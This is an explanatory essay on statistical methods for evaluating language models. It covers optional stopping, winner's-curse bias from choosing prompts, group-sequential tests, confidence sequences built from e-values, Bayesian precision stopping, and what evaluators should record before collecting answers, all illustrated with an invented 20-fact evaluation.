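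If the researchers had stopped at the interim look, they would have published a gain nearly twice the largest final estimate. The difference may be due to luck, or the later tasks may have differed from the earlier ones. They disclose that they saw the result before deciding to continue and that they didn't adjust the p-values for it. Looking at an interim result does no damage if the researcher will collect the same data whatever it shows, but a reader usually can't tell what would have happened after a different result.

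### Choosing the analysis afterwards

Choosing *K* after comparing the results is a form of optional stopping, and it inflates the false-positive rate just as much even though the researcher collects no new data. Suppose a researcher has three answers for each of 20 facts, tests the first answers alone and then the averages of all three, and reports whichever result is significant. The two tests are correlated exactly as two looks at the data would be, so the false-positive rate is again 7%.

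Evaluations offer many more choices than this, including retry policies, the handling of refusals, prompt wording and the choice of model (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Vaccaro simulated a test of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 specifications. Depending on the specification, the language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. In studies with human participants, recruitment costs limit how many versions researchers can try. Running a model again takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers needn't report the versions they abandoned.

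When a researcher picks the version with the highest score, that score tends to be too high because the version was chosen partly for its luck. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose a researcher tries five equally good prompts on the same 20 facts, with three answers each. With the variances of the paired comparison above, the highest of the five scores will exceed the true mean by about 5 points on average.

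Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They searched for better prompts for 11 models with two automatic methods. Scoring every shortlisted prompt on the evaluation questions and reporting the highest score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference values, depending on the subject and the search method.

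This was enough to reverse conclusions. One model, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. At one search budget, the winning prompt appeared to raise this to 21.4%, but the reference value was 19.3%, slightly worse than the default. For mathematics with prompts found by random search, reporting the winner's score correctly showed whether the tuned prompt beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases. Zhang and colleagues' method, which weights the prompts using one part of the questions and scores them on the rest, was right in 42 of the 44.

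The comparison favours their method somewhat. The reference value is for a rule that spreads weight across the shortlisted prompts, as their method does, so part of the gap comes from a difference between rules, not from luck. Choosing on some questions and scoring on others is still sound advice, but with only 20 facts, splitting them leaves very few for either task.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a related problem with coding agents. Results from the year used for tuning overstated each gain, and data from a later year showed by how much. The study also reports that a few repeated attempts are enough to pick out a good piece of work, but that ranking the systems that produced it takes tens of runs.

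### Dropping the facts that disagree

If an evaluator discards facts with mixed answers as unreliable, the score represents a different set of facts. In the invented evaluation, keeping only facts with three identical answers raises the expected score from 60% to about 62%. The change is small because most of those facts are ones the model either always or never gets right.

It can be much larger. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a model attempted each of 150 software tasks eight times and succeeded in 34% of runs. It solved 14 tasks every time and 65 never. An evaluator who kept only those 79 tasks would report 14/79, or 18%, about half the rate across all 150 tasks. (The study itself kept tasks with two to six successes, to find where failures begin.) Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on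 more efficient evaluation, that a subset of test items chosen using earlier responses may no longer represent the full benchmark.

Dropping mixed facts also makes the model look perfectly consistent, because it removes all evidence that the model's answers vary. If the model gets a fact right in two tries out of three, its underlying rate of correct answers on that fact is usually between 0 and 1, and the average belongs in the score. Some questions are ambiguous and should be dropped, but the evaluator can find those by reading the questions before seeing any answers.

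## Which rules allow data to be added in stages?

An evaluator who finds that 20 facts are too few to settle a question can add more data and still report valid error rates. The evaluator can base the decision to continue on something other than the result, or use a test that allows for repeated analyses. Many Bayesians would say that neither precaution is necessary, because the reason for stopping does not change the evidence in the data.

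### A pilot that estimates only the variances

To choose the number of facts, an evaluator needs the between-fact variance *B* and the within-fact variance *W*, which are rarely known in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating them in a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. If the study will end in a significance test, the evaluator has to set *n* and *K* from the variances alone, without regard to the score.

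Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% interval that extends 10 points on either side of the score, and a pilot with 20 facts and three answers each gives *B* = 0.18 and *W* = 0.06. The number of facts needed is

*n* = 1.96² × (*B* + *W*/*K*) / 0.10²

which is 93 facts with one answer each or 77 with three. The pilot facts count towards the total, so the evaluator who keeps *K* at three writes 57 more facts, collects the answers and runs the test once.

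A pilot this small gives only a rough plan. In the invented evaluation, the variance of the 20 fact averages is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.03, or 15%. The planned number of facts could therefore easily have been 65 or 88 instead of 77.

Resizing the study in this way has almost no effect on the false-positive rate. If the fact averages were normally distributed, their mean and variance would be statistically independent, so a sample size based on the variance would be unrelated to the mean. This isn't quite true of scores between 0 and 1. When a pilot happens to score far from 50%, its variance tends to be slightly smaller, so the study adds fewer new facts and the pilot makes up more of the final sample. For a study that grows from 20 facts to about 100, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.2%.

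Having the analysis script print only the variances, *B* and *W*, helps but doesn't fully hide the mean score, *μ*. For right-or-wrong scores, *B* + *W* = *μ*(1 − *μ*), so anyone who sees a total of 0.24 can work out that the mean is near 40% or 60%. The evaluator should therefore write down the formula for *n* before running the pilot.

### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

An evaluator who wants to stop early when the result is clear needs a stricter test at each look at the data. In a *group-sequential design*, the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance and sets the thresholds so that the false-positive rate across all looks is 5%.

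If a researcher analyzes the results after 20 facts and again after 20 more, the first look uses half of the final data, so the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.71. Pocock's rule requires the estimate to be at least 2.18 standard errors from the tested value at both looks (p below 0.029), instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 2.80 standard errors at the first look (p below 0.005) and 1.98 at the second (p below 0.048), so it is much stricter early and close to the usual threshold at the end. A researcher who planned two looks and gets p = 0.08 at the first continues under either rule and applies that rule's second threshold after 40 facts.

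When each fact gets one answer, scored right or wrong, the evaluator can compare exact binomial p-values with these thresholds. The table shows how many correct answers are needed to conclude that the population mean is above 50%. The tests are two-sided, so a score equally far below 50% would also be significant.

| Rule | Correct out of 20 | Correct out of 40 | Exact false-positive rate over both looks |
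|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold at each look | 15 | 27 | 6.7% |
| Pocock | 16 | 28 | 2.5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 17 | 27 | 3.9% |
| Chosen for these sample sizes | 16 | 27 | 4.5% |

The standard rules, especially Pocock's, are stricter than they need to be because the number of correct answers is a whole number. An evaluator who knows the sample sizes in advance can search for a better pair of limits, such as 16 out of 20 and 27 out of 40. With three answers per fact, the exact calculation doesn't apply, but the evaluator can run a t test on the fact averages at each look and compare its p-value with the same thresholds.

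To keep 80% power, a study with two looks must allow for a maximum number of facts 11% larger than a single-test study needs under Pocock's rule, or 1% larger under O'Brien and Fleming's. If the true difference is as large as the one the study was designed to detect, a two-look study needs fewer facts on average than a single-test study: 15% fewer under Pocock's rule and 10% fewer under O'Brien and Fleming's. If there is no difference, almost every two-look study runs to its maximum.

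The thresholds depend on what the evaluator adds. In the invented evaluation, if the second stage adds two more answers about each of the original 20 facts, the first look already has 83% of the final information. The two tests then agree more often, and a constant threshold of p < 0.036 is strict enough. That threshold assumes the variances are known, so 0.029 is safer.

*Alpha spending*, which Lan and DeMets proposed in 1983, allows for looks that don't happen on schedule. It replaces the fixed thresholds with a function that sets how much of the 5% the evaluator may have used by the time a given share of the information has been collected. A version that behaves like Pocock's rule allows 3.1% at the halfway point. If only 15 of the planned 40 facts are ready at the first look, it allows 2.5%, and the evaluator calculates the final threshold from what remains. The timing of the looks still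 mustn't depend on the results.

Arviv and colleagues applied the Pocock version to recorded results for 206 models that process images and text, on 31 benchmarks. They started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time. Their framework lets the evaluator stop when a difference is significant, when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, when the interval is narrow enough, or when more data is unlikely to reveal a useful difference. Stopping once the interval extended 2.5 points on either side of the score saved 80% of the examples. Stopping when more examples hardly narrowed the interval saved 44% and made it only 0.13 points wider on each side.

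The 80% reduction comes mainly from accepting less precision, because an interval based on a fifth of the examples is about 2.2 times as wide. The reduction is useful when a benchmark has more examples than anyone needs, but a set of 20 facts is not that large. In the invented evaluation, an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points would require about 1,475 facts asked once each, even with no allowance for repeated looks at the data. The method also assumes independent observations and a roughly normal test statistic. Each fact's answers therefore have to be averaged into one observation, and the resulting interval is for the population the facts come from.

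### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Group-sequential designs require a plan for looking at the data as it comes in. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each new observation. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true mean. This lets the evaluator look as often as they like, stop for any reason, or continue past the original maximum sample size.

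One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a candidate value for the mean. To test a mean of 50%, the gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each fact, decides how much to stake on a correct answer. After the answer, the money is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*X* − 0.5)

where *X* is the score on the fact and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *λ* = 1, a correct answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the mean really is 50%, these average out to 1, so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality says that somebody who starts a fair game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. If the money reaches 20, the evaluator can therefore reject 50% with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however many times they looked.

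The amount of money is an *e-value*, and the series of amounts over time is an *e-process*. A two-sided test puts half of the initial stake on a mean above 50% and half on a mean below it. With bets of size 1, the total passes 20 if the model gets 16 of the first 20 facts right, or 29 of the first 40. Those limits are close to Pocock's, even though the evaluator may check the results after every fact. To get an interval, the evaluator runs a separate game against each candidate mean and keeps the means for which the money has never reached 20.

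The size of the bet affects power but not validity. A bet of 1 is ideal if the true mean is 75%. If the true mean is 60%, the same bet loses money in the long run and the test will probably never reject 50%, whereas a bet of 0.4 would slowly make money. Practical methods therefore use the earlier scores to set each bet before the next score is known.

### Why the sequence must be updated once per fact

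The game has to be fair at every step, given the results so far. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) state formally in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that if the candidate value is true, each multiplier must have an expected value of at most 1, conditional on all earlier results.

Repeated answers about the same fact violate this condition when the claim is about a population of facts. In the invented evaluation, the true mean is 60%, so a game against the hypothesis of 60% should be fair. The first answer about a newly drawn fact is correct 60% of the time, as required. But after a correct answer, the next answer about the same fact is correct 90% of the time, so a gambler who bets on another correct answer will make money even though the hypothesis is true.

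The problem remains even if the gambler never changes the bet. With two answers per fact and a bet of *λ* on each, the expected multiplier per fact is

1 + *λ*²*B*

because the two scores have covariance *B*. With *λ* = 1 and *B* = 0.18, it is 1.18 per fact, so after 20 facts the expected amount is 1.18²⁰, or about 27 units instead of 1. With three answers per fact, it is about 3,900. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the evaluator may reject the true mean far more often than 5% of the time.

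To avoid this, the evaluator collects all *K* answers about a fact, averages them and updates the game once. The average still lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value for a newly drawn fact is the population mean, regardless of the results on earlier facts. If the evaluator draws facts by article, they update the game only after finishing the whole article. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) follows the same rule when comparing two systems. Each observation is a sampled condition on which both systems have run, and its score is the difference between them.

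For a claim about a fixed list, each answer can count separately if the evaluator chooses the fact at random each time. Suppose the evaluator picks one of the 20 listed facts before each question, with equal probability and repeats allowed. The chance of a correct answer is then always the mean rate for the list, even if the same fact has just come up. Asking three times in a row about each chosen fact would make the game unfair again.

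### What the 2026 methods guarantee and save

Hsu and Shekhar estimate the mean rate on a fixed list of questions. They use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right, then favour the questions that should narrow the interval fastest. Bad predictions can make the interval wider, but it remains valid. In simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and picking them uniformly at random often did about as well as the more elaborate rules. One reason is that a question with a very small chance of selection must receive a large weight when it is chosen, which forces the gambler to bet cautiously.

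*CELEUS* (2026) estimates the average score of a fixed pool of recorded answers while checking as few as possible. A smaller language model guesses the score of each unchecked answer. The method checks the answers where the guess seems most likely to be wrong, and corrects for having favoured them. Its interval covers the pool average whenever checking stops.

On three benchmarks with between 68,000 and 128,000 items, *CELEUS* reached an interval 5 points wide after checking 3,156, 3,242 and 5,840 answers, which is 54% to 62% fewer than a standard e-process needed. Much of the gain came from accounting for the pool's finite size, since a version that sampled uniformly and had no help from a smaller model still needed 37% to 46% fewer. In a separate simulation, Cer-Eval, an earlier method that adapts its grouping of the items to the data, missed the true value in 16% of runs instead of the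 intended 5%, while *CELEUS* missed it in 2%.

This method needs fewer labels, such as human judgments of whether an answer is right. The model under test still has to answer every question in the pool, so the method is little help when the main expense is writing facts or training models on them. It also treats each recorded answer as fixed, so the pool average doesn't account for variation between answers to the same question.

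To extend the interval from the pool to the population, *CELEUS* widens it on each side by

√(ln(2/0.025)/(2*N*))

where *N* is the size of the pool and 0.025 is half of the allowed error. For 68,000 items this adds 0.6 points, but for 20 facts it adds 33. The correction alone would fill a 5-point interval unless the pool had at least 3,500 facts. It is so large because it assumes nothing about the variance. An evaluator with 20 facts would do better to bet directly on the fact averages.

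Hait considers a population made up of several groups, such as topics or languages, whose weights the evaluator fixes in advance. If only the weighted average matters, the evaluator can draw each item from a group with probability equal to its weight and run a single confidence sequence. Running a separate sequence for each group also allows claims about each one, but with *J* equally important groups, it makes the interval for the overall average at least √*J* times as wide. With four topics, the interval would be twice as wide, so the same precision would require about four times as many facts. It therefore helps to decide how many topics need their own guarantee before the first look at the data.

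### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator may want to know the score only to within a few points. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents Bayesian software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. After each batch of answers, the software fits a hierarchical model of the item rates and computes an interval that has a 97% probability of containing the mean under that model. By default, collection stops when this interval is less than 5 points wide. As a fallback, it stops when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

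Pilditch tested the software on nine combinations of benchmark and scoring method. Each planned run had 200 items (198 in one case) and ten answers per item. Every run finished, but the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided 57% to 97% of the answers, or 59% to 84% for the three combinations with right-or-wrong scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the final score by 0.006 on average across all nine.

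The fallback can stop a run whose interval is still wide, but none of the nine runs ended under it. Eight reached the width target. The ninth, which scored writing on an 11-category scale, ended under a separate rule for scores spread over many categories, once the software had measured that spread precisely enough. Pilditch tested the fallback only on artificial data, with a much looser setting than the default.

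The difference of 0.006 is between the scores from part of a run and the whole run, on the same items. In the three right-or-wrong tests, the shortened runs still included every item, and the software had mostly cut repeated answers. The test with a score near 50% stopped after about four answers per item, and the one with a score near 5% stopped after fewer than two. The small difference is therefore further evidence that later repeats hardly change the score on a fixed set of items. It does not show how close either score is to the mean for similar items.

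The interval, too, is for the mean of the items tested. In a simulation with between 20 and 100 items, Pilditch compared it with the population mean instead, and nominal 94% intervals covered that mean only about 80% of the time. Nearly all of the gap can be explained by the interval leaving out *B*. The simulated item rates had an intraclass correlation of 1/11 and each item had ten answers, so *B* and *W*/*K* were equal. Leaving out *B* therefore makes the interval too narrow for the population mean by a factor of √2, which reduces the expected coverage to 82%. This explanation is simpler than Pilditch's, which attributes the gap to the limited sample size and the indirect link between the model and the population mean.

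The gap in coverage would be much larger if an interval for the list of facts were used for the population mean. With the variances of the invented evaluation and ten answers per fact, a 94% interval of this kind would cover the population mean only about 26% of the time. The simulation used fixed sample sizes, so stopping early could reduce coverage further.

The software has a safeguard for rare successes. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing that width with the target. In one artificial dataset with a true rate of 0.65%, collection without the safeguard stopped after 120 answers with an estimate of 2.7%. With the safeguard, collection continued to 910 answers and the estimate was 0.8%. A safety evaluator looking for rare dangerous behaviour would want a similar safeguard.

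In the invented evaluation, a 5-point interval for the 20 listed facts would require about 23 answers per fact. An interval of the same width for the population of facts would require about 1,800 facts, each asked once.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Pilditch defends the method with the *stopping-rule principle*, according to which the reason for ending data collection is irrelevant to what the data show. Suppose two researchers each find that a model gets 12 of 20 facts right. One had always planned to stop at 20, while the other would have continued if they had been less happy with the score. For any candidate mean *μ*, the probability of these particular answers is proportional to *μ*¹²(1 − *μ*)⁸ in both cases. If the researchers started with the same beliefs, Bayes' theorem gives them the same conclusions, even though their plans differed.

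The opposing view is that a reader needs to know how often a procedure leads to false claims. A Bayesian who starts with all means equally plausible, and adds data until the 95% interval excludes 50%, will eventually stop even if the true mean is exactly 50%. Somebody who published only such intervals could report an effect every time.

Both arguments are mathematically correct because they concern different guarantees. Whatever the stopping rule, the 95% Bayesian interval contains the true mean 95% of the time on average over means drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each particular mean. A smooth prior gives a true mean of exactly 50% zero probability, so failures there don't affect the average. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether "no difference" is a serious possibility. It usually is when a researcher tests whether training changed a model, so a smooth prior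 describes that situation badly.

A Bayesian can repair this by giving 50% its own prior probability. A *Bayes factor* then measures the evidence against 50%. It is the probability of the data if the mean could be anything, divided by their probability if the mean is 50%. With a uniform prior over the alternatives, the Bayes factor is about 10 for 16 correct answers out of 20 and about 44 for 17. This Bayes factor is also an e-value, so if the mean is 50%, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The Bayesian can therefore ignore the stopping rule and still give the critic a controlled error rate.

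Stopping for precision is less open to abuse than stopping for significance, since a narrow interval isn't in itself a favourable result. It isn't completely neutral, because intervals for right-or-wrong scores are narrowest near 0 and 100%, so a lucky streak can end collection early. The principle also assumes a prior fixed beforehand. Pilditch acknowledges that the software's model for single items breaks this condition by adjusting its prior to the data, although the model for the overall mean does not.

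Precision stopping seems reasonable for an internal estimate of how well a model performs, if the interval is for the right estimand. A controlled error rate is the better standard when other people will rely on a claim that training worked or that a model is safe, because they may not share the evaluator's prior and the evaluator may have a stake in the answer.

### More facts, more answers or neither?

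A valid rule for adding data doesn't show that adding data is worthwhile. An evaluator can decide at each planned look as follows.

1. Check whether the interval includes a value that would change the decision, such as a pass mark. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Calculate the interval after the next stage, assuming that the score stays the same. If it would still include that value, stop or plan a much larger stage.
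3. Compare *B* with *W*/*K*. If *W*/*K* is larger, collect more answers about the same facts. Otherwise add facts.
4. If there are no new facts to add, calculate the interval from *B*/*n* alone. If that is still too wide, stop, because no number of answers will be enough.

The comparison in step 3 is a rule of thumb for facts that take some effort to add. If new facts take no effort, adding them is always the better choice. If the amount of effort is known, the formula for the best *K* is more accurate than the rule of thumb.

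Suppose the first stage of the invented evaluation has 20 facts with three answers each and a score of 60%, the pass mark is 40%, and the evaluator planned two looks under Pocock's rule. The standard error is 10.0 points, so the interval is 60% plus or minus 21.8 points, or 38% to 82%, which just includes the pass mark. If 20 more facts were added and the score stayed at 60%, the standard error would fall to 7.1 points and the interval would run from 45% to 75%, which excludes the pass mark. If the true mean is 60%, there is an 82% chance that the interval after the second stage will exclude the pass mark, so the evaluator should run that stage.

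If the pass mark is 50%, the same 20 extra facts would probably be wasted. The expected interval of 45% to 75% still includes 50%, and the chance of a clear result is only 14%. Even without correcting for repeated looks at the data, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10 points would take 77 facts.

More answers wouldn't help in either case. With three answers per fact, *W*/*K* is 0.02 and *B* is 0.18, so nine tenths of the remaining variance comes from the choice of facts. Even with unlimited answers, the interval would extend at least 18.6 points on either side of the estimate. If nobody can write more facts, the evaluator can report that the population result is inconclusive, or limit the claim to the 20 listed facts.

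The advice can reverse when comparing two similar models. The relevant variances are then *D*, the variance of the true differences across facts, and the answer noise, (*W*<sub>A</sub> + *W*<sub>B</sub>)/*K*. In the paired example with one answer per fact, *D* is 0.03 and the answer noise is 0.12, so more answers are a sensible next step. Suppose the observed difference is 15 points with a standard error of 8.7. Two more answers per fact from each model would reduce the standard error to 5.9, and 20 new facts asked once each would reduce it to 6.1. Either would be enough for a significant result under Pocock's rule if the difference stayed at 15 points. The evaluator can choose whichever takes less effort, 40 more answers from each model or 20 new facts with 20 answers from each. At four answers per fact, the two variances are equal, and after that new facts are normally the better choice.

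### What to record before the first answer

A reader can check a staged evaluation only if the evaluator wrote down the rules before seeing any results. The record should contain:

- the estimand, including whether the claim is about the listed facts or a wider population, and the unit of analysis;
- the value or difference that matters for the decision;
- the method for adding data, with the number of looks, their sizes and the threshold at each, or the formula for the bets or the prior;
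- the largest *n* and *K* that the evaluator will collect, and the rule for choosing between them;
- the source of the facts for later stages;
- the model version, wording, sampling settings and grader, which must stay the same throughout;
- the treatment of refusals, technical failures and ambiguous questions.

If the evaluator writes the second 20 facts after seeing which of the first 20 the model failed, the new facts may be easier or harder than the first 20, and no threshold corrects for that. It is safer to write all 40 at the start and put them in random order. The order needs checking even when software runs the evaluation. Pilditch's method assumes that items are in random order, but the evaluation framework it works with doesn't shuffle them unless the user asks it to.
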